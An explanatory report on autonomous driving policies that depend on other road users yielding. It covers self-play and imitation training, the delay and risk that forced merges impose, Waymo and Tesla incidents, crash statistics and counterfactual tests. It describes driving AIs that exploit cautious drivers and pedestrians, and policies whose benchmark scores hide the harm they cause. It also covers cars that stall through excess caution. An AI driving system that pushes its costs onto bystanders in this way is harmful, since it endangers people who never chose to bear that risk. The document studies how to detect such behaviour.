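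For CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues removed the path everywhere except inside junctions, so that the agent could choose where to change lanes. They also extended its view, including from 8 m to 50 m behind. In an early comparison, the two changes together reduced its rate of collisions with vehicles from 1.41 to 0.91. An agent that sees only 8 m back cannot detect a fast car approaching from further behind in the lane it is about to enter, so some abrupt cut-ins may result from this limited view.

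The published scores are not enough to separate these causes, because they don't show whether the agent had seen the other car, whether it could choose when to move, or how hard the other driver braked.

### Training against copies of itself

Self-play is one alternative to scripted drivers. The policy being trained controls every vehicle in the simulation, so the other drivers improve along with the ego vehicle. A copy that always yields will lose time to copies that move into the gaps it leaves, so the traffic may become less accommodating than IDM drivers.

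Jaeger and colleagues discuss two self-play systems, GPUDrive and GIGAFLOW. GIGAFLOW trained on a trillion samples, counting every vehicle in the simulation, and its simulator produces over a million a second. On Val14 with IDM traffic it scored 93.8, against 93.1 for a version of CaRL that CaRL's developers had tuned to the benchmark and trained on a billion samples. GIGAFLOW also transferred to other simulators. Jaeger and colleagues expect self-play to make policies more robust to varied traffic.

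Self-play alone does not make a policy considerate. If each copy is rewarded only for its own progress, a copy that cuts in loses no reward for making another brake. The copy behind learns to brake because a crash would end its run. Training can therefore settle into a pattern in which copies cut in whenever they can, yielding only to avoid a crash. Every copy takes both roles, but the algorithm credits each action only with the reward of the vehicle that took it. To change this, the reward would have to include other vehicles' outcomes.

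Copies can also develop conventions that people do not share. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow passage, and the copies have settled on letting the car with the longer route go first. They never collide or hesitate, so training does not change this behaviour. A human driver does not know the convention. If the human goes first half the time for unrelated reasons, both drivers go in a quarter of encounters and both wait in another quarter, so the policy fails in half of its encounters with people.

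GIGAFLOW reduces this danger by varying the weights in the reward, so that one network learns many driving styles and is trained alongside all of them. Its developers then have to choose which style to use on the road. More varied partners make it harder for a private convention to persist, but they all still come from the same training. GIGAFLOW's high score on Val14 does not show that the danger is gone, because the IDM drivers in that test are not human either.

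### What imitation copies from assertive drivers

Learning from recordings avoids both scripted drivers and private conventions, since the other people in the recordings are real. But the usual training objective is to match what the human driver did, so a merge that made someone brake hard is as good an example as one that inconvenienced nobody. A network that reproduces the range of human driving will reproduce some of the pushy merges.

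How many forced merges a planner copies depends on whose driving it learns from. Karnchanachari and colleagues told their drivers to drive naturally and safely. They used only manual driving, because recordings that include automated driving may teach a planner less desirable behaviour. Drivers given these instructions probably force fewer merges than drivers in ordinary traffic, although "naturally" still allows some assertiveness.

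A policy that imitates considerate drivers can also end up forcing merges. In the side-road example, a network that cannot detect the approaching drivers' signals may learn only that people pull out in 305 of 1,000 encounters, and then pull out at random at that rate.

| | Times a car pulls out | Approaching driver yields | Approaching driver does not yield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human drivers, who see the signals | 305 | 277 | 28 |
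| Imitator, which does not | 305 | 134 | 171 |

The policy trained to imitate human drivers pulls out exactly as often as they did, but six times as many approaching drivers fail to yield. Some of those who do yield brake only because a car is in the way. Most of the human drivers pulled out after someone had offered to let them in, but the policy copies their movements without detecting whether anyone has offered.

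## What the other road users pay

A driver who brakes for a forced merge loses time, comfort and some of their safety margin, even if the cars never touch. The objectives and benchmark scores that shape driving policies mostly leave these losses out. Measuring them means comparing what happened to the driver with what would have happened otherwise:

imposed cost = the person's cost after the ego vehicle's action − the same person's cost under the baseline.

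The baseline is what would have happened otherwise. The same merge can look very harmful, slightly harmful or even beneficial to other road users, depending on which baseline an analyst chooses.

### The follower's lost time

In the earlier merge, the follower was travelling at 25 m/s when the ego vehicle moved in 10 m ahead at 17 m/s. Suppose the follower immediately brakes at 3.2 m/s², the minimum deceleration that avoids contact, and the ego vehicle then speeds up or leaves the lane. Slowing to 17 m/s takes 2.5 s and puts the follower 10 m behind where they would have been. Returning to 25 m/s at a gentle 1.5 m/s² takes another 5.3 s and loses 21.3 m more. The follower loses 31.3 m in total, a delay of about 1.25 s at the original speed.

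In general, a driver who slows from speed v to speed u, braking at b and then accelerating at a, loses

time lost = (v − u)²/(2v) × (1/b + 1/a).

A follower who brakes harder (a larger b) loses less time. At 6.4 m/s², the loss is only 1.05 s, so measuring delay alone would make the more frightening version of the merge look less harmful.

If the ego vehicle then stays in front at 17 m/s, the follower loses another 0.32 s for every second spent behind it, or 19 s after a minute.

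### How the baseline changes the answer

Now suppose the ego vehicle's lane is ending and another driver is queuing behind it. If the ego vehicle waited for the follower to pass, the queuing driver would lose 3 s. Suppose also a typical human driver would have sped up to 22 m/s before merging. The follower could then have braked at 1 m/s² and lost 0.3 s, and the queuing driver would have lost nothing.

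| Baseline | Delay imposed on the follower | Extra braking imposed on the follower | Delay imposed on the queuing driver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No ego vehicle | 1.25 s | 3.2 m/s² | 0 s |
| Ego vehicle waits | 1.25 s | 3.2 m/s² | −3 s |
| Typical human driver merges | 0.95 s | 2.2 m/s² | 0 s |

Compared with waiting, the forced merge saves the two other drivers a combined 1.75 s. But the follower, who had priority, loses time while the other driver saves it. Exploitation depends on what happens to each person, so a total can hide it.

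Comparing traffic with and without the ego vehicle measures the burden of having it on the road. This is useful for a city deciding how many driverless taxis to allow, but it also counts delays that even a faultless driver causes by taking up space. In an earlier example, the car that pulled into a two-second gap delayed the driver behind by 2.2 s, and driving more courteously would not have avoided this.

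A waiting ego vehicle is the better baseline for judging a single manoeuvre, because it isolates the effect of the decision to go. The baseline still needs a realistic end to the wait. If the ego vehicle would otherwise have waited ten minutes, avoiding that delay could seem to justify almost any merge. And if the ego vehicle lets the follower pass, it may have to push in front of the next driver instead.

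The typical human driver is the natural baseline for asking whether people are worse off when software replaces human drivers, but this baseline doesn't count the harm done by ordinary inconsiderate driving. According to the figures given earlier, only 25% of drivers yielded to pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights on 35 mph roads. By this standard, an automated car that failed to yield three times out of four would do no harm, although pedestrians would still wait as long as they do for human drivers.

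### Crash risk, lost turns and changed habits

The added crash risk matters more than the 1.25 s delay, which hardly matters to most people. Some of that risk falls on people who never encounter the ego vehicle directly. Suppose a third car is 25 m behind the follower, also travelling at 25 m/s, and the ego vehicle stays at 17 m/s. If the third driver brakes as hard as the follower did but starts later, the gap between their cars shrinks by 8 m for each second the driver is late, so braking one second late leaves 17 m. A driver who looks at a phone for slightly more than 3 seconds hits the follower, while the ego vehicle is undamaged.

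When a driver doesn't yield at a crossing, a pedestrian who had priority has to wait for another driver to stop. If each approaching driver independently stops with probability p, an average of (1 − p)/p vehicles will pass before one stops. That is 0.3 vehicles if 75% of drivers stop, 2.3 if 30% do and 9 if 10% do. With one vehicle every 10 seconds, the average wait is 23 seconds if 30% of drivers stop and 90 seconds if 10% do, both far longer than the follower's delay. The pedestrian may have to wait on a narrow island in the middle of the road.

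Stress is harder to quantify. If, as Soni and Fox suggest, the pedestrians in their experiment were partly avoiding the discomfort of having a vehicle too close, crowding someone harms them even when injury is unlikely. The harm is presumably greater at 30 mph, but the vehicle in the experiment only crept along, so extrapolating from it would be guesswork.

People may also change their habits after being cut off. A driver who gets tired of cars moving into a two-second gap might start leaving one second, which at 25 m/s shortens the gap by 25 m on every journey, even with no autonomous vehicle nearby. Parents might take a longer route to avoid a crossing. These harms occur days later and elsewhere, so an analysis of a single merge or crossing will miss them.

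### Who pays most

Cautious people are likely to bear more of the burden than bold ones. In the earlier example, the planner pushed harder against the careful driver. Similarly, at a crossing, a car can more easily drive past a pedestrian who hesitates than one who steps out briskly. Someone who walks slowly or has a child by the hand cannot easily step out briskly.

Pedestrians and cyclists also risk the worst injuries if a prediction is wrong, because they have no bodywork around them. According to SFist, a 2026 CNN investigation of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, found that San Francisco residents had reported close calls involving pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Complaints cannot show how often close calls happen or whether human drivers cause fewer of them, but these complaints involve people who find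 it difficult to give way at the last moment.

The benefit goes to the ego vehicle's passengers, who chose the ride, and to anyone queuing behind it. The person who yields may never have agreed to share a road with driverless cars, and the few seconds saved inside the vehicle do not compensate them.

### One policy across a fleet

A driving policy copied to every vehicle in a fleet repeats the same choice wherever the same situation comes up, so it affects far more people than one impatient human driver does. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) said its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. If a fleet of that size made one forced merge every 1,000 miles, an invented rate, it would make 4,000 a week. At 1.25 s per merge, the drivers behind would lose a total of 83 minutes a week, which is trivial across a large population. But if one merge in 2,000 met a driver too distracted to brake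 in time, there would also be two crashes a week, which would account for nearly all of the harm.

Using copies of one policy across a fleet also concentrates the burden on certain people. Driverless taxis follow demand, so a pedestrian may meet the same policy at the same crossing every morning. Human drivers vary, so someone ignored by one driver may find the next more considerate.

A software update can make thousands of vehicles more assertive within days, or correct bad driving behaviour as quickly. No campaign aimed at human drivers could do that. But shared software can also make a whole fleet fail at once. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an apparent shutdown of Apollo Go's driverless taxis in Wuhan in April 2026, when cars stopped across the city, some on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

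A fleet could also change the data that developers train on. If people learn that its cars don't stop, more of them will give way, and new recordings will contain more yielding. A model trained on those recordings would predict yielding with greater confidence, although people would be yielding out of wariness of the cars.

### Driverless cars at a crossing

The best-known complaint about yielding comes from Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop at a marked crossing in one week of December 2024 or shortly before. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* describes the test, in which Fowler put one foot on the crossing and waited. He did this more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about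 three times in ten. The amount of traffic and the presence of a second pedestrian made no consistent difference, though darting into the road did make a car stop.

Waymo replied that its cars check for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward movement, and also take into account the speed and distance of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars alongside don't. There are sensible reasons for this. Many people stand near a kerb without wanting to cross, and a pedestrian who walks out in front of one stopped car may be hit by another in the next lane.

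Someone with one foot on the crossing may be standing still because a car is coming. If the software treats the pause as a sign that the person doesn't intend to cross, the car goes first even though the person wanted to cross. Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that self-driving cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on a marked crossing, which might encourage human drivers to do the same.

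The choice of baseline matters here too. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that the road had a 35 mph limit and that many human drivers in Fowler's video didn't stop either. The cars' three-in-ten yielding rate is close to the 25% measured for human drivers at other crossings with that limit, so the cars may have driven much as people do there. Still, each time a car failed to yield, the pedestrian waited longer than if it had stopped. Twenty-odd attempts at one crossing are too few to judge the whole fleet, and Fowler heard from friends who found the cars too careful on quiet streets.

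Waymo acknowledged that it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians, but doesn't appear to have announced a specific change. Complaints continued in 2026. The CNN investigation included allegations that Waymo cars failed to yield to pedestrians. In September, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a two-year-old had fallen on a San Francisco crossing and that, by her father's account, a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of her. Waymo said the car would not have hit her. Both accounts could be true, since a stop that the vehicle calculates to be safe can still terrify a parent.

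### "Confidently assertive" cars and Mad Max mode

Waymo's cars had a reputation for extreme politeness. The Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalled in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo car and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the car reliably let the human go first. By late 2025 that had changed. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, who said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

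Bindley describes a Waymo car at a multilane four-way stop that avoided waiting its turn by setting off with the car beside it. In another case, a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as a man using a crossing had cleared its front. He was startled but apparently did not have to change his pace, so the harm to him was stress rather than delay. In other incidents, such as an illegal U-turn, the cars broke a rule without clearly making anyone give way. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents and said the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road, which can sometimes conflict.

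Tesla lets the driver choose the driving style of its Full Self-Driving system, which steers, brakes and accelerates but which a human has to supervise. Shepardson (2025) reports in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* that in October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about a faster profile called "Mad Max". Social media users had said that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. Tesla had reposted a description of the mode weaving through traffic while remaining "super smooth". A lane change can feel smooth inside the Tesla and still force the driver behind to brake hard.

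NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas with the system. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and then crashed. A year later, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency was reviewing a petition about Tesla's driverless taxis, which it estimated at about 1,000 vehicles. The petition and the Mad Max complaint both concern speeding, which can harm others, but neither measures how often other drivers had to brake.

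None of these cases shows what the software was relying on. At Fowler's crossing, a car's plan might have depended on the pedestrian waiting. The car might equally have failed to detect the foot on the road, predicted that the pedestrian didn't want to cross, or kept going to match the traffic alongside. All four would look the same on a phone video. At the four-way stop, the car may have used the neighbouring vehicle as a shield without expecting anyone to brake. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the vehicle's forecasts and the plans it rejected, or tests in which the other road user behaves differently.

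### What excessive caution costs

Ludwick argues for assertiveness because cars that are too passive become disruptive, especially in a city as busy as San Francisco. One of Bindley's interviewees once sat for several minutes in a Waymo car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which would have held up anyone behind them too. If a car waits 30 seconds longer than necessary, four drivers behind it who have no obligation to wait for it lose two minutes in total, almost 100 times what the follower loses in the forced merge.

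Crash reports support Waymo's case more strongly. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing when hit from behind | Crashes |
|---|---:|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
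| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

According to the review, a moving Waymo hit someone and may have shared the blame in only one of the 78 crashes, when it struck a child near a school. The other mistakes Waymo's cars made were almost always stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

In the worst example, a routing error in October 2025 sent a car onto a freeway it was not equipped to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 m past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles went round it over the next two minutes or so. The driver of a fifth tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The stationary car had forced everyone arriving from the ramp to change lanes at short notice, which imposed the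 same kind of risk as an aggressive merge.

Even correct caution can lead to a crash when others aren't paying attention. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports a crash in which, by Waymo's account, a human driver rear-ended its car while it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely. Cars should still yield to pedestrians, but their safety when braking also depends on the driver behind.

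The review supports the claim that caution causes most of Waymo's serious mistakes. It cannot show that forced merges are rare, because it started from crash reports. Waymo's cars could cut in often without adding to the 78 reports if the drivers behind always braked in time.

### What the crash statistics count

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 841 crashes (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also found 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

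Independent research found a smaller effect in the same direction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where the complaints about yielding are concentrated.

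Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's totals are hard to interpret because the company constantly changes its software and vehicles. Waymo may have driven the older miles with a more timid policy than its current one. The figures still allow a rough check. Waymo had also reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes through December 2025, after 170.7 million miles. The reduction was the same after about 100 million more miles, all driven after Bindley's article. If greater assertiveness had sharply increased injuries, the reduction should have shrunk.

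Rear-end crashes, the type most relevant to forced braking, fell less than most other types. Through December 2025, Waymo's cars were in 57 rear-end crashes that caused injury, 44% fewer than the 102 expected for human drivers, while crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%. There is some evidence against the idea that Waymo's cars provoke rear-end crashes by cutting in or braking abruptly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in the IIHS study, other vehicles ran into the back of autonomous vehicles 40% less often than they did into human drivers' cars. Half of the rear-end crashes in Understanding AI's review involved a car waiting at a sign or light, where cutting in is an unlikely cause.

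These statistics are good evidence about injuries. They leave out most of what the follower pays in a forced merge, for several reasons.

When a car cuts off another driver who then brakes just in time, there is no crash, so crash records don't include the event. They also don't include delay, whether an assertive car or a timid one caused it.

Waymo's comparison also omits some of the crashes that do follow, because it includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo vehicle. If the third driver in the earlier example hits the follower, the crash is left out because nothing touched the merging car. The comparison would also omit the pickup truck that fell from the freeway. Waymo has a fair reason for excluding such crashes from both sides of the comparison. Police databases do not list vehicles that nothing touched, so including these crashes for Waymo alone would exaggerate its crash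 rate.

The figures through December 2025 also cover only surface streets, so they cannot show whether a car merges considerately at 25 m/s on a freeway, where a late reaction is most dangerous.

Even after a collision, the crash report may not show which vehicle forced the other to react. Understanding AI describes a vehicle run by Zoox, another driverless taxi company, that was changing lanes when an SUV already in the new lane hit it. The report does not make clear whether the Zoox had cut the SUV off. Tesla redacts the narratives from its crash reports.

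In ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, criticised the IIHS study for counting collisions and leaving out unsafe driving that didn't cause one. Banafa also mentioned a traffic jam on 4 July, which companies did not have to report.

Regulators can act on such conduct when they learn of it. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents would not appear in a count of injury crashes. They became known because they happened in front of police or road crews, but a driver who brakes for a merging car usually doesn't report it to the authorities. Arizona lawmakers proposed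 making companies report near misses to regulators, but according to SFist the bill failed to advance.

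## Tests that reveal reliance on others' yielding

A forced merge doesn't appear in crash statistics if the driver behind brakes in time, and ordinary tests rarely include a driver who doesn't. Testers therefore have to create or search for such encounters. They can change how other road users behave in a simulator, examine the plans the software chooses, or compare its effect on other drivers with a human driver's.

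### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose 1% of following drivers fail to brake in time for a tight merge. A developer who tests 200 such merges has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of encountering none of these drivers, and the policy then gets a perfect safety record. The developer needs about 300 merges for a 95% chance of encountering at least one. A fleet that makes 100,000 such merges a day encounters about 1,000 of these drivers.

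Running more merges helps only if some of the test drivers fail to brake. Simulated drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) always brake, so a million merges among them would reveal no more than a single merge would. A test-track driver who knows a merge is coming will probably react faster than a tired commuter.

Importance sampling makes a rare behaviour more common in the test and then corrects for its increased frequency. Suppose 1% of following drivers are assumed to fail to brake in time, and the simulation raises this to 50%. In 200 merges, the ego vehicle meets about 100 such drivers. If it escapes 10 of them by speeding up and crashes with the other 90, each crash gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated crash rate is 90 × 0.02/200 = 0.9%. The tester sees 90 crashes where ordinary sampling would have produced one or two, but the accuracy of the estimate depends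 on the accuracy of the assumed 1%.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Autoware.Universe crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often. That rate includes all crashes, so it doesn't show how many happened because the system relied on others to yield.

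Five tests look for that dependence more directly.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Run a scene with and without the ego vehicle | A closed-loop simulator with reactive agents | Extra braking and delay for each road user |
| Make other drivers slower or less willing to yield | Simulated drivers with adjustable behaviour | Collisions and progress at each setting |
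| Replace the traffic model | At least two independently built traffic models | Changes in collisions and progress |
| Check plans against traffic that does not yield | The plans that the planner chose | Share of plans that would end in a collision |
| Compare induced braking on real roads | Logs of merges by the ego vehicle and by human drivers | Difference in how hard followers braked |

### With and without the ego vehicle

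The tester takes the starting positions and speeds from a recording and runs the scene with the ego vehicle in it. The tester then repeats the run without the ego vehicle, keeping everything else the same, including any random variation in the other drivers. Subtracting the second run from the first gives each road user's extra braking and delay.

In the merge example, the follower would have held 25 m/s in an empty lane, so the test attributes all of its braking to the ego vehicle. That braking is at least 3.2 m/s², and it delays the follower by about 1.25 s even if the ego vehicle soon moves away. Deleting the ego vehicle from the recording would not work, because the recorded follower would still brake.

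The result depends on how well the simulated drivers represent real ones. The test can also miss the ego vehicle's effect on another driver when something else would have caused the same effect. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem in reverse, where a tester removes objects to find out which ones made the ego vehicle stop. If two objects both block its path, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Adding each object separately to an empty scene shows that both do. Similarly, if the ego vehicle and a van cut in front of a follower together, the follower brakes for the van even when the ego vehicle is absent, so the tester should also run the scene with the ego vehicle but without the van.

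The second run can replace the ego vehicle's driver instead of removing the car. In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for nine language models that drove cars through a simulated city. They compared each model with the simulator's own driving software, keeping the tasks and the other drivers' settings the same. In the scenes with several model-driven cars, fewer of the surrounding vehicles reached their destinations in time with any of the models than with the simulator's software.

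Other drivers may have been late because the ego vehicle drove slowly in front of them, not because it forced its way into their lane. Among the models with published speeds, averages ranged from 11.4 to 19.2 km/h, and the slowest model had no collisions. Yang and colleagues normally ended a run 10 seconds after the last required arrival in the reference run or the last scheduled event, so a slow car could hold others up past that limit. To tell obstruction from cutting in, a tester needs to know when each driver braked and what the ego vehicle was doing at the time.

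### Less cooperative drivers

A policy that relies on other drivers yielding should perform worse as they yield less often or more slowly. The tester repeats the same encounters while changing the share of drivers who yield and how long they take to react, then plots collisions and completed manoeuvres at each setting.

The table compares two invented policies. The committed policy enters the lane every time and crashes whenever the follower refuses to yield. The cautious policy begins to move over but returns to its lane if the follower refuses.

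| Followers who yield | Committed policy: merges | Committed policy: crashes | Cautious policy: merges at first attempt | Cautious policy: crashes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A test in which everyone yields cannot distinguish a policy that relies on yielding from one that doesn't. Varying other drivers' reaction delay is just as revealing as varying whether they yield. In the merge example, only followers who take longer than 0.85 s to react hit the ego vehicle, so someone who tested only half-second delays would see no crashes.

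Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of test into a check that the car performs while driving. It simulates the next second several times. In each run, one nearby vehicle stops reacting to anybody and instead brakes at 2 m/s², holds its speed or accelerates at 2 m/s². With K nearby vehicles and M replacement behaviours, the average collision probability is

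P_C = (runs that end in a collision)/(K × M).

If P_C is no higher than a chosen limit, the car uses its learned policy. Otherwise, a simpler rule-based driver takes over.

Hart and Knoll tested this on a simulated motorway merge. After training, the learned policy reached its goal in only 32% of runs and crashed in 48%. With the limit set at zero, the learned policy was in control 76% of the time, the car reached its goal in 99.8% of runs, and there were no collisions. They ran 250 episodes at each limit, and a car that crashed in 1.2% of merges would still have about a 5% chance of completing that many without a crash.

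The limit matters because P_C is an average. With four nearby cars and three behaviours, there are 12 runs, so one collision gives P_C = 8.3%. A plan that crashed if one particular driver failed to slow down would pass under a limit of 10%.

The one-second horizon is also too short for the merge example. A follower who accelerates at 2 m/s² hits the ego vehicle 1.1 s after it enters the lane, one who holds speed hits it after 1.25 s, and one who brakes at 2 m/s² hits it after 1.55 s. The simulation stops before any of these replacement behaviours leads to a crash, and a later check would detect the danger only once the ego vehicle was already in the lane. Simulating two seconds past the moment of entry would have revealed the danger.

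Human testers can also play the uncooperative driver. In *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a person drives one of the cars in a simulation, changing lanes suddenly, stopping in front of the automated vehicle and deliberately blocking its path. Researchers then replay the recorded driving against different planners. This endangers nobody, and people obstruct the vehicle more inventively than a fixed formula does. However, a replayed driver cannot respond to a new planner, so the method can test how a planner handles outright refusal to yield but not how it negotiates.

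### Replacing the traffic model

Running the same scenes with a different traffic model can expose a policy that depends on the original model. The nuPlan results showed that a change in score can have many causes, so the tester has to look at which encounters changed.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed real streets in simulation and ran four planners in 656 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair began identically, but the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements in one and reacted to the ego vehicle in the other.

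| Episodes with a collision | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ego vehicle at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Ego vehicle not at fault | 195 | 9 |

The rise in at-fault collisions was not statistically significant. Most of the other collisions disappeared because reactive drivers braked instead of rear-ending an ego vehicle that had left its recorded path.

The same change could hide a forced merge. *AETHER*, like nuPlan, does not count a collision against the ego vehicle when a faster vehicle hits it from behind. In the merge example, a replayed follower would hit the ego vehicle and a reactive follower would brake and avoid the collision, so neither version would count against the planner. The published results don't show how many of the collisions that disappeared followed a cut-in, so a tester would need to check what the ego vehicle did just before each one and measure how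 hard the reactive drivers braked.

Li and colleagues also repeated the same test to measure chance variation, and 5–6% of episodes switched between collision and no collision. When they replaced their traffic with a few IDM vehicles, 52% of episodes switched for one planner and 45% for another, and the first planner's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. These switching rates are far above chance variation, but the IDM traffic was sparser as well as different in behaviour. A fair replacement would keep the number of vehicles the same. Developers should also keep at least one traffic model out of training, because the policy may otherwise learn that model's behaviour too.

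### Plans that need someone to yield

A developer with access to the planner can test for reliance on yielding without waiting for a bad outcome. For every plan the planner chose, software can project the other road users forward at their current speeds and check for a collision. The share of plans that result in a collision shows how often the planner depends on someone yielding.

The forced merge fails this check, with contact after 1.25 s. The gentler version, in which the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² after moving over, also fails, with contact after 1.55 s. A follower who reacts instantly has to brake at 3.2 m/s² in the first case but only 1.2 m/s² in the second. The check should therefore record how much braking each plan requires, as well as whether it requires any.

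George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure something broader, which is how many of another person's options an action removes. They compare what the ego vehicle did with what people would normally expect it to do:

reduction = (options after the expected action − options after the actual action)/(options after the expected action).

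A result of 1 means the other person has no safe option left, and a negative result means the action gave them more safe options. In one grid example, an agent has six safe moves if its neighbour stays put and five if the neighbour moves towards it, so the reduction is 1/6, or 0.17.

A real vehicle's acceleration varies continuously, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible accelerations into small ranges and adds up the safe ones. When a simulated robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, it removes 30% of the pedestrian's options. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10% more options.

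A simplified calculation applies this to the merge. Suppose the follower can choose any steady acceleration from −10 to 2 m/s², a range of 12 m/s², and people expect the ego vehicle to stay in its lane. The table's figures include a reaction delay, which the published metric omits.

| What the ego vehicle does | Follower's delay | Accelerations that avoid contact | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
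| Stays in its lane | Any | −10 to 2 m/s² | 0 |
| Merges and accelerates | None | −10 to −1.2 m/s² | 0.27 |
| Merges and holds speed | None | −10 to −3.2 m/s² | 0.43 |
| Merges and holds speed | 0.5 s | −10 to −5.3 m/s² | 0.61 |
| Merges and holds speed | 1 s | None | 1 |

The metric is useful here because it doesn't depend on what the follower does. A forced merge gets the same value whether or not the follower brakes in time, whereas a crash count makes the ego vehicle look safer when the follower happens to be alert.

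The metric's main weakness is that its result depends on which action people are assumed to expect. If they expected the ego vehicle to speed up to 22 m/s before merging, the follower would have needed to brake at only 0.45 m/s², and the reduction for an instant reaction would be 0.29 instead of 0.43. The metric also treats every lost option as equally important, so it does not distinguish between a driver who has to lift off the accelerator and one who has lost an option they would never have used. Slowing down can count as assertive if it leaves a vehicle in someone's way for longer. That seems right for a car that stops across a junction, but it could penalise one that slows out of caution. The 2025 version also needs too much computation to run while a car is driving.

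The basic metric, like the test that removes one vehicle at a time, fails when two vehicles block the same options, because changing or removing just one vehicle restores none of them. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the actions of several agents together. In their example of a robot crossing a line of pedestrians, the robot alone removes none of one pedestrian's options, but the robot and another pedestrian together remove two. The group version could identify two driverless taxis from the same fleet that together box in a cyclist when neither would alone. So far it works on a grid, not on real traffic.

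### Searching road logs

Most recorded driving involves little interaction, so analysts need a way to find the few encounters that matter. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* provides an interactivity score, which measures how much knowing one driver's future changes the forecast for another. For a particular plan a, the influence on the other driver's behaviour b is

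influence(a) = Σ p(b | a) × log[p(b | a)/p(b)].

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast that uses the plan and the one that doesn't. The interactivity score averages it over the plans that the first driver might follow:

score = Σ p(a) × influence(a).

Suppose a car has a 20% chance of merging. The model predicts a 90% chance that the follower will brake if the car merges and a 5% chance if it doesn't, or 22% overall. With natural logarithms, the influence is 1.06 for merging and 0.11 for staying, and the score is 0.2 × 1.06 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.30. If the follower's chance of braking were the same either way, the score would be zero.

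The researchers, mostly from Waymo, calculated the score for 8.9 million pairs of road users. When the model received the other driver's actual path, its forecast generally improved more for pairs with higher scores, but the improvement shrank among the pairs with the very highest scores. Many of those highest-scoring pairs were close together and almost stationary.

The score for a pair of road users is the same in both directions, so it does not identify which one gave way. It can also be high by coincidence, as with one pair of cars in parallel lanes that were both slowing for a traffic light. The score is therefore useful for selecting scenes for simulation or human review, but not for counting forced yields.

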